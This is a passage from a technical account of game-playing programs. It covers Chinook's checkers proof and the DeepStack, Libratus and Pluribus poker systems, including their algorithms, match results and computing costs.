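The proof depends on the databases, which had been wrong before. In 2001 two other programmers, Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice, independently computed the smaller databases and got results that differed from Chinook's. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) traces the difference to a few thousand errors in Chinook's seven-piece results, which had passed all the team's consistency tests. The team found the errors before computing the larger databases. They checked all later results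 for consistency and had parts of the proof verified independently. An isolated mistake deep in the tree would be very unlikely to change the final answer.

### A guaranteed draw and a good player

A program can follow a perfect drawing strategy and still be bad at winning, because the proof does not necessarily show how to exploit an opponent's blunders.

Chinook had this problem long before the proof. At the 1990 US championship, its search had found a draw by move ten in eight of its 32 games. Schaeffer reports that it won two of those games because its opponents later made mistakes, but in the other six it did nothing to make the draw harder to hold. The team then gave draws slightly different scores, so that the program would choose positions where a person was more likely to make a mistake. In April 1994 it beat Derek Oldbury, then the official human champion, with nine draws and three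 wins, all three in games it had calculated to be draws.

Programs could play checkers better than any human without a proof that solved the game. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of at least five such programs by 2004, three years before anyone had solved checkers.

### A small team with many machines

The 1996 account of Chinook's title has four authors, and the 2007 proof has eight. Around 1991 Schaeffer counted seven people with "varying degrees of commitment", plus a volunteer grandmaster. The team was small even by the standard of ten authors, although it worked for a very long time.

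Most of the computers belonged to other people. Lake and colleagues used up to 90 workstations at once, many on the desks of professors and graduate students. Their software paused when an owner came back and restarted once the machine had been idle for ten minutes. At times it produced about three-quarters of the department's network traffic. The US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lent them time on a parallel supercomputer, and the computer maker Silicon Graphics sponsored both Tinsley matches.

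Chinook had no training run, so the closest equivalent to a final-run cost is the cost of computing the databases and the proof. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that the first 13 trillion database positions took 15 processor-years. At that rate, all 39 trillion would take about 45 processor-years. The forward search assigned 15.1 million positions to programs that normally spent up to 115 seconds on each, adding another 55 processor-years. At an assumed five cents per processor-hour, the total of 100 processor-years would cost about $44,000.

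The total cost was much higher, but no one published it. In about 1991, Schaeffer estimated that the project could use $100,000 a year even if a sponsor provided all the computing for free. This was the amount the team wanted rather than what it spent, and it excluded the salaries of university staff.

The team used alpha-beta search and much else from computer chess, proof-number search from Victor Allis, and opening analysis published over more than a century. Ken Thompson, who pioneered endgame databases in chess, built their first five-piece databases. But they had no existing championship program to start from, and no large laboratory had built one before them. Chinook therefore meets all three conditions for a counterexample to the big-team explanation, although the long neglect of checkers surely made the task easier.

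### Better methods and faster machines

Between the two Tinsley matches, Chinook moved to a computer with twice as many processors, each five times as fast, which let it search at least two plies deeper. The team also gave it twelve times as much opening knowledge and more than three times as many database positions. They made these changes together and published no ablation, so the contribution of each is unknown.

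The Chinook team thought that searching deeper had stopped helping much. In chess, deeper search had reliably made programs stronger, but when the team played versions of Chinook against each other at different depths, the gains shrank as the searches got deeper. They concluded that further improvement would have to come from knowledge. The checkers programmer Martin Fierz objected that 40-game matches were too short for the differences to be statistically significant, but when he repeated the experiment in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994* (2003), he thought the conclusion seemed right.

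For the databases, hardware mattered more. In the early 1990s the borrowed workstations and the supercomputer solved about 425 million positions a day. From 2001 to 2003 the group ran an updated version of the same program and averaged about 23 billion a day, mostly on three or so dual-processor machines and occasionally on a larger one. In a month the group recomputed the eight-piece databases, which had originally taken seven years. The main improvement in method was better compression, which halved the size of those databases.

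The methods made the biggest difference in the proof. Even on very optimistic assumptions, alpha-beta alone would have had to search about 10²¹ positions, and a database of the whole game would have needed around 10¹⁸ bytes. The group combined databases with forward search and needed only about 10¹⁴ searched positions and a few hundred gigabytes. No plausible increase in computer speed between 1989 and 2007 could have made up for a ten-million-fold difference in positions searched.

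But the combined method still needed better hardware. In 1996, Schaeffer and Lake believed that existing technology was good enough to solve checkers, and that the proof might require searching as few as 10⁹ positions. The proof was completed 11 years later, after a search of 100,000 times that many positions.

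## DeepStack and Libratus: university groups and two-player poker

Chinook could search ahead because both checkers players see the whole board. In poker, each player holds cards that the other can't see, so that kind of search doesn't work. Two university projects overcame this problem. DeepStack, built by ten people at the University of Alberta and in Prague, beat a pool of professionals in late 2016. Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading specialists in January 2017.

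Both programs played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of the most popular kind of poker. Each player gets two private cards. Five public cards follow in stages of three, one and one, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each stage. A player can fold and lose the chips already bet, call by matching the other player's bet, or raise by any amount up to all their chips. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins. A decision point is one combination of the cards the player to move can see and the bets so far. Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁴ in the limit version, where bet sizes are fixed.

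### Why hidden cards defeat ordinary search

In checkers, the best move depends only on the current position, but in poker it also depends on what the opponent probably holds. The opponent's bets give some evidence of that, but how much they reveal depends on how the opponent would have bet with other cards. A move can also become bad if it is predictable, because opponents learn to fold against someone who bets only with strong hands.

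Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show the difficulty with a game called Coin Toss, whose players are here called Alice and Bob. Only Alice sees how a fair coin lands. She can sell the coin, which earns her 50 cents if it is heads and costs her 50 cents if it is tails, or she can play on, in which case Bob must guess how it landed. She pays him $1 if he is right and receives $1 from him if he is wrong.

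If Bob always guesses heads, Alice sells when she has heads, plays on when she has tails, and averages 75 cents. If he always guesses tails, she averages 25 cents. His best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time. Playing on then earns Alice an average of 50 cents with heads and loses her an average of 50 cents with tails, the same as selling in each case, so her overall average is zero.

Swapping the two selling prices changes Bob's best strategy to guessing heads 75% of the time, even though nothing about the guessing has changed. A program that searched forwards from Bob's guess would not take the selling prices into account, so it could not find his best strategy in either case.

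Bob's mixture is an equilibrium strategy, so Alice can't average more than zero against it, even if she knows the percentages. In heads-up poker the dealer has an advantage, but the players take turns as dealer, so an equilibrium strategy at worst breaks even in the long run. It isn't designed to exploit weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. But there are many more ways to make costly mistakes in poker, so an equilibrium strategy can win a lot of money from people.

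Researchers measure a strategy's weakness by its exploitability, which is how much more it loses on average to a perfect counter-strategy than an equilibrium strategy would. They express it in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Always folding loses 750 mbb per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizable winning margin.

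### Learning from regret

Both programs used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play. Regret is the difference between what another action would have earned and what the chosen action did earn. If *R*(*a*) is the total regret so far for not having chosen action *a*, and *R*⁺(*a*) is the same number with negative values replaced by zero, regret matching chooses the next action with probability

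$$\sigma(a) = \frac{R^{+}(a)}{\sum_b R^{+}(b)}$$

If no action has positive regret, it chooses at random with equal probabilities.

*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) works through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round. In the first round, the player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. The third round below continues their example.

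| Round | Player | Opponent | New regret (rock, paper, scissors) | Total regret | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The player has reached the equilibrium after three rounds only by luck, and the next round will probably move the probabilities away from it. When both players use this rule, the average of their strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

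A poker hand involves a series of decisions, and a choice early on affects which later ones ever come up. A group at Alberta solved this problem in 2007. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, kept a separate regret total for every action *a* at every decision point *I*:

$$R^{T}(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi^{t}_{-i}(I)\,\bigl[u^{t}(I,a) - u^{t}(I)\bigr]$$

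The bracket is the gain from always choosing *a* at that point instead of following the current strategy. The weight π is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there if the player tried to get there. The regret is called counterfactual because π assumes the player tries to reach that point, whether or not the current strategy would. Suppose calling would win 1 chip, folding would lose 1, and the player currently does each half the time, so the average result is zero. If π is 0.1, the regret for calling rises by 0.1 and the regret for folding falls by 0.1.

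Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game can't exceed the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points, so the program can reduce the regret at each point independently. If both players' average regret falls below ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. The bound on the error is proportional to the inverse square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

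### Abstraction and the solution of limit hold'em

Even so, CFR has to store numbers for every decision point, and the full game had too many. Researchers usually dealt with this through abstraction, solving a smaller game that keeps most of the strategy of the real one. They grouped similar hands and treated them identically. In no-limit games they also allowed only a few bet sizes, so the program might treat a $101 bet as $100. In 2007 the Alberta group sorted limit hold'em hands into ten groups per betting round, which cut the game from 9 × 10¹⁷ states to 1.65 × 10¹². Solving that version took less than 14 days on four processors.

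By 2015 the group no longer needed abstraction for limit hold'em. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe using a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regret totals to zero so that the algorithm can return to an action that has long looked bad as soon as it becomes useful. They ran it for 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 cores each, using 900 core-years and 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

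The resulting strategy can lose at most 0.986 mbb per hand on average. Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" solved because someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have about a one-in-20 chance of finishing behind. The project had four authors. Oskari Tammelin, whom Bowling and colleagues list as unaffiliated with any institution, came up with the idea for CFR+.

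That approach could not work for no-limit hold'em, which has more than 10¹⁴⁰ times as many decision points. No-limit programs still depended on abstraction, which weakened their play. In 2015 Carnegie Mellon's Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb per hand. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested leading abstraction-based programs with a method that uses little computation to find ways to beat them. Each program could lose more than 3,000 mbb per hand, four times as much as it would lose by folding every hand.

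### Solving part of a game safely

A program could play more precisely by working out a detailed strategy only for the situation it has reached. Coin Toss shows how this can go wrong. Suppose Bob's rough strategy for the whole game is to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise give up and pay Alice $1. He also expects her to play on 75% of the time when the coin lands heads and 50% of the time when it lands tails. Alice can average 50 cents against his strategy by selling heads and playing on with tails.

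When Alice plays on, Bob's rough model implies a 60% chance of heads. If he trusts that number and solves only the rest of the game, he'll always guess heads. Alice can respond by playing on only with tails, which raises her average to 75 cents. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe subgame solving, because the opponent doesn't have to keep following the model.

Safe subgame solving modifies the subgame so that the opponent can take a fixed payoff instead of playing on. Against Bob's rough strategy, playing on is worth nothing to Alice with heads and 50 cents with tails. Bob now solves a game in which she can take those amounts. He can always fall back on his rough strategy, so the solution never has to give her more than that with either side of the coin. Guessing heads between 50% and 75% of the time satisfies this condition. If he guesses heads 62.5% of the time, the most Alice can average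 falls from 50 cents to 37.5 cents.

Bob's new strategy still isn't perfect, but it's certainly no more exploitable than the old one. Researchers at Alberta had published the basic method in 2014, originally to save memory by reconstructing strategies instead of storing them.

### DeepStack

DeepStack repeats the safe calculation every time it has to act, instead of storing a strategy for the whole game. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving. Between actions, DeepStack keeps two lists. The first is its range, the probability of each hand it could be holding given how it has played so far. The second gives an upper limit on what the opponent should be able to win with each hand they could hold.

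At each turn, DeepStack follows these steps:

1. Build a tree of possible continuations that includes only a few bet sizes and usually stops at the end of the current betting round.
2. Run CFR on the tree 1,000 or 2,000 times, with the opponent's list as the way out. A neural network estimates the values where the tree stops.
3. Choose an action at random according to the resulting probabilities, and throw away the rest of the strategy.
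4. Update both lists. If DeepStack would bet 80% of the time with a pair of aces and 20% with a pair of fours, a bet makes aces four times as likely as before, relative to fours.

The opponent's actions require no update. DeepStack also starts each calculation from the actual pot, so it never has to round an unusual bet to a preset size.

The network in step 2 takes both players' ranges, the public cards and the size of the pot, and returns a value for every possible hand of each player, whereas a value function in chess or backgammon returns one number for a position. It needs the ranges because the value of a hand in poker, such as a pair of kings, depends on which hands both players would have played to reach that point. CFR changes the ranges on every pass, so the program has to run the network again each time.

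Training used no human games. The team generated 10 million random situations with four public cards showing, solved each one with CFR, and trained a network to predict the solutions. They then solved 1 million random situations with three public cards, using the first network where the calculation stopped, and trained a second network on the results. The first set took more than 175 core-years and the second took half a GPU-year. During play, DeepStack ran on one gaming graphics card and took three seconds to act on average, compared with 15 for the human players.

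The team also proved that DeepStack comes as close to an equilibrium as desired if the network is accurate enough and CFR runs long enough. But the proof requires a tree with every bet size, and the version that played people used only a few.

### How good were DeepStack's opponents?

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 professionals from 17 countries, who played 44,852 hands online. DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb per hand (95% confidence interval). Much of that uncertainty comes from luck with the cards, so the team subtracted the estimated effects of this luck and of DeepStack's own random choices. This method introduces no bias even if the estimates are poor. The adjusted win rate was 486 ± 40 mbb per hand.

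DeepStack almost certainly beat these players, but it is much less clear how good they were at this game. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm object that the players were not specialists in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the earlier leading programs. The margin supports the first objection. A loss of 486 is about two-thirds of what a player would lose by folding every hand, which is hard to reconcile with top-level heads-up play.

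The players also had weak incentives. The top three won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars, and the others won nothing. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 hands they had agreed to play. DeepStack beat those 11 by 394 mbb per hand, and ten of the individual results were statistically significant. The best player, Martin Sturc, lost an estimated 70 ± 119 mbb per hand, which is compatible with a tie.

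Moravčík and colleagues have evidence that doesn't depend on the opponents. The test that won more than 3,000 mbb per hand against older programs found no weakness in DeepStack and lost to it by at least 350. But the test can detect only relatively simple flaws. DeepStack was clearly an expert player, but these matches did not establish whether it was superhuman.

### Libratus: a blueprint with details filled in during play

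Unlike DeepStack, Libratus started with a strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint strategy. Brown and Sandholm first used abstraction to reduce the game from 10¹⁶¹ decision points to about 10¹². They kept every hand separate in the first two betting rounds but grouped hands after that, sorting the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last round into 1.25 million groups. The program then played against itself using a version of CFR that samples only part of the game in each iteration and usually skips actions that have done very badly. Skipping those actions made the algorithm about three times as fast.

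Libratus followed the blueprint for most of the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it used the blueprint only to estimate what each opposing hand was worth, and solved the rest of the game in much greater detail, without grouping hands. It solved the remaining game again whenever the opponent bet, which Brown and Sandholm call nested subgame solving. It used unsafe solving for the first of these calculations in each hand, because that worked well enough in practice, and safe solving for the rest.

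They also improved the safe method. The older version protected against every hand the opponent could hold, including hands any sensible player would have folded earlier. Libratus allowed such hands to do a little better, as long as playing them was still a mistake. In Coin Toss, Alice gives up a 50-cent sale when she plays on with heads, so Bob can let her win up to 50 cents when she plays on. He can then use his ideal strategy of guessing heads 25% of the time again.

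Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit in poker games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The figures are in mbb per hand, and lower is better.

| Game | Blueprint only | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, smaller | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Two rounds, larger | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three rounds | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving was best in one game and disastrous in another, while the safe method always helped.

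Libratus's developers tested versions of it in the full game against Baby Tartanian8, their own program, which had won the 2016 computer poker championship. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb per hand, roughly a tie. With nested subgame solving, Libratus won by 63 ± 28. It therefore needed the calculations during play to beat the previous best program.

The last part of Libratus repaired the blueprint overnight. In the early rounds, the program still rounded unusual bets to the nearest size in the blueprint, and the professionals could look for sizes where this caused mistakes. After each day's play, Libratus picked three bet sizes that its opponents had used often and were far from any in the blueprint, then calculated proper responses to them on the supercomputer. The repairs would have worked against anybody, because they corrected Libratus's own strategy rather than targeting the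 players' weaknesses.

### The match against four specialists

Dong Kim, Jason Les, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay played Libratus at a Pittsburgh casino for 20 days in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm write in *Libratus* that all four were among the top ten heads-up no-limit specialists. The players studied the program together throughout the event. Each was guaranteed $20,000 of a $200,000 prize fund, and most of the rest depended on their results relative to one another, so they had far more reason to concentrate than DeepStack's opponents had.

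Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands and beat each of its four professional opponents. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that the professionals finished $1,766,250 behind in chips. Treating the hands as independent gives a P value of 0.0002, which corresponds to an uncertainty of about ±80 mbb per hand. Even the low end of that range is above the 50 mbb per hand that professionals consider sizable. Four players are a small sample of the world's best, but the result is good evidence of superhuman play, and much better than the evidence for DeepStack.

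### What 15 million and 25 million core-hours count

Most accounts give Libratus's computing as about 15 million core-hours, but some give 25 million. The lower figure covers preparation. *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) describes it as time spent before the competition, and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess* describes it as two months of developing strategies and lists the machines used for play separately. The higher figure is Brown and Sandholm's total for the whole project. Communications of the ACM describes the 25 million as computing during play and at night, but Brown and Sandholm's breakdown shows that those uses took only about 6 million.

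The table prices that breakdown at two and five cents per core-hour. Five cents is an assumed commercial rate, the same as for Chinook. Two cents is roughly what the public paid for Bridges, the Pittsburgh supercomputer that ran Libratus. The US National Science Foundation paid $17.2 million for it, including operation until November 2019, according to TribLive's *Meet Bridges, a computer that beats you at poker*. That comes to 2.1 cents per core-hour if its 846 nodes had 28 cores each and ran constantly for four years.

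| Use | Core-hours | At 2 cents | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and evaluation | 13 million | $260,000 | $650,000 |
| Blueprint | 6 million | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| Subgame solving | 3 million | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Overnight repairs | 3 million | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | 25 million | $500,000 | $1,250,000 |

The core-hour totals probably include idle cores. Libratus used only 14 of the 28 cores in each node. Running the 196 nodes assigned to overnight repairs around the clock for 20 days would take 2.6 million core-hours counting all 28 cores, or 1.3 million counting 14, and the reported figure is 3 million. The program may therefore have needed only about half the reported computation, though anyone renting whole nodes would still pay for all 28 cores.

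The blueprint, the nearest thing to a final training run, used 24% of the project's total computation. That is close to the 22.6% that Denain and Wu estimated for the company MiniMax, so in at least this academic project, the main run was also a small part of the total.

DeepStack was much cheaper. Its 175 core-years would cost about $77,000 at five cents per core-hour, and half a GPU-year about $9,000 at $2 an hour. These figures cover only the published training data, not experiments or failed runs. Canadian public computing centres provided the machines.

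### Two people and most of a supercomputer

Both teams built on earlier work. Libratus used CFR and safe subgame solving, both of which came from Alberta, and CFR+ for its calculations during play. IJCAI's *Libratus live demonstration* describes it as the culmination of two decades of research in Sandholm's laboratory. DeepStack used many of the same methods, mostly from its own group, along with standard deep-learning software. Since 2006, dozens of research groups and hobbyists had also compared their poker programs in an annual competition. Researchers had not neglected poker the way they had checkers, so easy gains left by neglect are a poor explanation for these results.

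The results also did not depend on a large company entering the field. IBM gave the DeepStack group a grant, and two of its members were on leave from IBM's Prague office, but the methods came almost entirely from universities. In the last stage, Carnegie Mellon's programs went from a clear loss in 2015 to a clear win in January 2017, the kind of rapid improvement that proponents of the big-team explanation attribute to large teams.

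Part of that jump came from more computing. Claudico had used only 2 to 3 million core-hours, according to TOP500's *Bridges supercomputer used to build AI model for beating humans at poker*. Sandholm credited better algorithms, and the tie between the blueprint alone and Baby Tartanian8 supports him, although the subgame solving that broke the tie needed 50 nodes for each game. Later work suggests that Libratus needed much of its computing because it had no way to stop solving before the end of the game. Solving that far took too much computing in the early rounds, so it needed a detailed blueprint for them. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) introduced a way to stop earlier that beat previous top programs with orders of magnitude less computing, and in 2019 Pluribus needed only 12,400 core-hours for its blueprint.

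DeepStack had a small staff, a low final-run cost and probably low total compute, but it built on many earlier results, and its superhuman strength is unproven. Libratus was superhuman and had only two authors, but it wasn't small in any other way. During the match it used about 600 of Bridges' 846 nodes. Brown and Sandholm got that time for free through a peer-reviewed allocation, and few research grants could have paid for it at market prices. Libratus is therefore strong evidence that fast progress doesn't require a large staff, but only weak evidence that it doesn't require a lot of computing.

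## Pluribus: less preparation and more calculation during play

The developers of Libratus then wrote Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of the game. In 2019 they reported that it had won money from a group of elite professionals. Pluribus started from a strategy that took eight days to compute on a single server, for about $144, whereas Libratus had needed about two months on a supercomputer.

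Pluribus needed less preparation mainly because it used depth-limited search, a way to look only a few moves ahead in a game with hidden cards. It worked out the details during play, so the strategy it prepared in advance could be very rough.

### No guarantee with six players

In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, but with three or more players it can lose. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to illustrate this. Each player in the game picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else.

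Suppose three players on a clock face each want to stand as far from the others as possible. Standing at 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, and so are 1, 5 and 9, and 2, 6 and 10. If Alice picks 12 from the first arrangement, Bob picks 5 from the second and Carol picks 6 from the third, each has followed an equilibrium, but Bob and Carol end up side by side. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can pick their equilibria separately and the combination is still an equilibrium.

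Nobody knows an efficient way to compute an equilibrium for a large game with many players. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the self-play method behind Libratus, still has a weaker guarantee that its average result in self-play will, in the long run, match that of the best single strategy in hindsight. This gives little indication of how well it will do against five unfamiliar opponents. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on theoretical guarantees and aimed to beat elite professionals consistently, which only experiments could confirm.

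### A coarse blueprint

Pluribus computed its blueprint through self-play, starting with random moves and using no human games. Like Libratus, it used a sampled form of CFR. Each pass has three steps:

1. Choose one player to update, and play out a hand with everyone's current strategies.
2. Return to each decision that player made and play out the other available actions too, including any further decisions they lead to.
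3. Update the regrets and the strategy as in ordinary CFR.

The earliest regrets come from nearly random play, so they are misleading. For the first 400 minutes, the program therefore shrank all its accumulated regrets every ten minutes, multiplying them by 1/2 after the first interval, 2/3 after the second, and so on up to 40/41. Regrets from interval *j* end up with the weight

$$\prod_{k=j}^{40}\frac{k}{k+1} = \frac{j}{41}$$

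so the first ten minutes count for only a fortieth as much as the last ten. In tests on parts of the two-player game, this discounting made the method converge about three times as fast.

After 200 minutes, the program also began to prune. On 95% of passes it skipped actions with extremely negative regret, except in the last betting round or when the action ended the hand immediately. On the other 5% it tried every action, so the regret of an action that had looked bad could still improve.

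Pruning also made the blueprint more precise. In each betting round after the first, Pluribus sorted all possible hands into 200 groups and used one strategy for each group. In the second round, a group contained about 6,400 different hands on average. A good player would already have folded many of these, and skipping them let the shared strategy fit the others better.

### Why a single value fails

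Libratus always solved the rest of the hand to the end, which would take far too much computation with six players. A program that stops earlier needs values for the positions where its search ends, and in a game with hidden information, a single fixed value for each position isn't enough.

Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, but Alice chooses first and hides her choice from Bob. Alice searches only as far as her own move and assumes that Bob will then play his equilibrium strategy, choosing each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero against that strategy, so she may end up playing rock every time. Bob could then switch to paper and win every round.

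*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* solves this by letting the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game when the search reaches its limit. In rock-paper-scissors, Bob might choose between the equilibrium strategy and three variations. Each variation makes one option five times as likely as each of the others, so the paper-heavy one plays paper 5/7 of the time and rock and scissors 1/7 each. The table gives Alice's average result.

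| Alice's choice | Bob at equilibrium | Rock-heavy | Paper-heavy | Scissors-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | −4/7 | +4/7 |
| Paper | 0 | +4/7 | 0 | −4/7 |
| Scissors | 0 | −4/7 | +4/7 | 0 |

If Alice always plays rock, Bob picks the paper-heavy strategy and she loses an average of 4/7 of a point per round. To avoid losing to any of his strategies, she must choose each option a third of the time. The search now finds this mix, even though Bob can't choose to play paper every time.

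Bob has to choose without knowing Alice's move. If he could choose separately for each of her moves, she would lose 4/7 whether she played rock, paper or scissors, and the search would again give every mixture the same value.

A few strategies are enough in practice, partly because a player can choose a different one at each stopping point they can tell apart. With ten strategies and 100 such points, the player has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

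DeepStack's neural network had solved the same problem differently, but generating its training data becomes more expensive with more players.

Brown, Sandholm and their colleague Brandon Amos first tested the new search in Modicum, a two-player program that ran on a four-core processor. They played three versions of Modicum against two earlier competition winners, Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot. The results are in mbb per hand, with 95% confidence intervals.

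| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one fixed value | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several strategies | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Search made most of the difference against Baby Tartanian8, but Modicum needed the choice of strategies to win. The winning margins were small.

### How Pluribus searches

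Pluribus mostly follows its blueprint in the first betting round and always searches after that. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, describe the procedure:

1. At the start of a betting round, estimate how likely each player is to hold each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, given the bets so far.
2. Build a tree of continuations with only a few bet sizes. If more than two players reached the second round, the tree stops at the end of that round or after the second raise, whichever comes first. In later rounds, or with only two players, it runs to the end of the hand.
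3. Wherever the tree stops early, let each remaining player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint. The others multiply its probability of folding, calling or raising by five and then rescale.
4. Run CFR on the tree, treating the choice of strategy as one more move. Estimate the results by playing out the rest of the hand with the chosen strategies.
5. Choose an action at random, using the probabilities for the cards Pluribus actually holds.
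6. If an opponent bets an amount that isn't in the tree, add it and search again from the start of the round.

If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, the version biased towards folding folds about 56% of the time, calls 33% and raises 11%. Step 4 calculates a strategy for every hand Pluribus could hold, so that its bets don't reveal its cards. Each search takes between 1 and 33 seconds.

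In Modicum, only the opponent could choose among strategies at the search's depth limit, which gave the opponent too much power and made the program play too defensively. In Pluribus, the program can also choose among strategies at that point.

Step 1 assumes that the opponents have been betting as Pluribus would in their place. This is a form of unsafe subgame solving, which sometimes did very badly in the Libratus experiments. Pluribus reduces the risk by starting each search at the beginning of the current betting round, which allows for opponents who have played differently since then. Brown and Sandholm accepted the remaining risk because unsafe search usually does better in practice and was about four times as fast in Pluribus.

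### The matches against professionals

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, one copy played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The pool included all four of Libratus's opponents. In the second format, one human played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies couldn't deliberately cooperate, since none received information about who its opponents were.

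Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played in the second format before the paper appeared. Facebook AI (2019), which collaborated on the project, later added a result for Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the world's best player of six-player hold'em.

| Format | Human players | Hands | Pluribus's margin (mbb per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 13 professionals in rotation | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
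| One human, five copies | Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| One human, five copies | Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| One human, five copies | Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

AIVAT, the method DeepStack's team had used, has already removed much of the luck from these figures. Suppose Pluribus would call half the time and fold half the time, and it estimates that calling is worth 100 chips and folding is worth nothing. It calls and wins 130 chips. AIVAT subtracts the 100-chip estimate for calling and adds 50, the average of the two estimates, for an adjusted result of 80. It makes similar corrections for the cards dealt. AIVAT cut the variance by a factor of about nine, so the same precision would otherwise have taken about 90,000 hands.

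Even so, the evidence that Pluribus beat five humans is only moderately strong. The result was significant in the one-tailed test that Brown and Sandholm used, with a P value of 0.028, but the usual two-sided 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb per hand, which includes zero. The evidence for Libratus's two-player win was stronger, with a P value of 0.0002.

A profit at a table of six also shows only that Pluribus played better than its opponents on average, and one of the humans might have been winning even more. The second format is a fairer test of individuals because a human who played as well as the five copies would break even in the long run. Elias and Ferguson together lost 32 mbb per hand with a standard error of 15, which is statistically significant, but Loeliger's loss was well within the range of chance.

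Pluribus was therefore very probably better than elite professionals as a group, and at least close to the best of them. This is good evidence of superhuman play, though weaker than the evidence for Libratus. Pluribus's opponents also had much less time to find weaknesses than Libratus's did over 120,000 hands.

### Comparing the cost with Libratus

The blueprint took 12,400 core-hours on a 64-core server. Brown and Sandholm calculated the $144 from spot prices, the discounted rates that cloud companies charge for spare capacity. That is about 1.2 cents per core-hour. At the two to five cents used above for Libratus, the run would cost about $250 to $620. Fortune (2019) gave 128,400 core-hours, but that would have taken the server 84 days instead of eight.

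Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) compares the 12,400 core-hours for Pluribus's blueprint with about 15 million for Libratus, a factor of about 1,200. But Libratus's blueprint alone took about 6 million, so the two blueprints differ by a factor of about 480.

Pluribus also used less hardware during play, even though it began searching earlier in each hand. It ran on 28 cores, one-fiftieth of the 1,400 for Libratus. Libratus used only half the cores in each of its machines, so the ratio of working cores was closer to 25 to 1.

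The saving came partly from better ideas and partly from Pluribus's blueprint being far less precise than the one Brown and Sandholm had computed for Libratus.

| Betting round | Different hands | Groups in Libratus's blueprint | Groups in Pluribus's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Second | 1.3 million | 1.3 million | 200 |
| Third | 55 million | 2.5 million | 200 |
| Fourth | 2.4 billion | 1.25 million | 200 |

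Pluribus could use so few groups because it searched from the second round on, so much of the reduction in blueprint size came from better search. But the games also differed. Pluribus's players started each hand with 100 big blinds instead of the 200 in Libratus's match, which leaves less room for repeated raises. Good players also fold most hands at their first turn in six-player poker, so strong play reaches a smaller share of the possible situations. However, each extra player makes the full game much larger.

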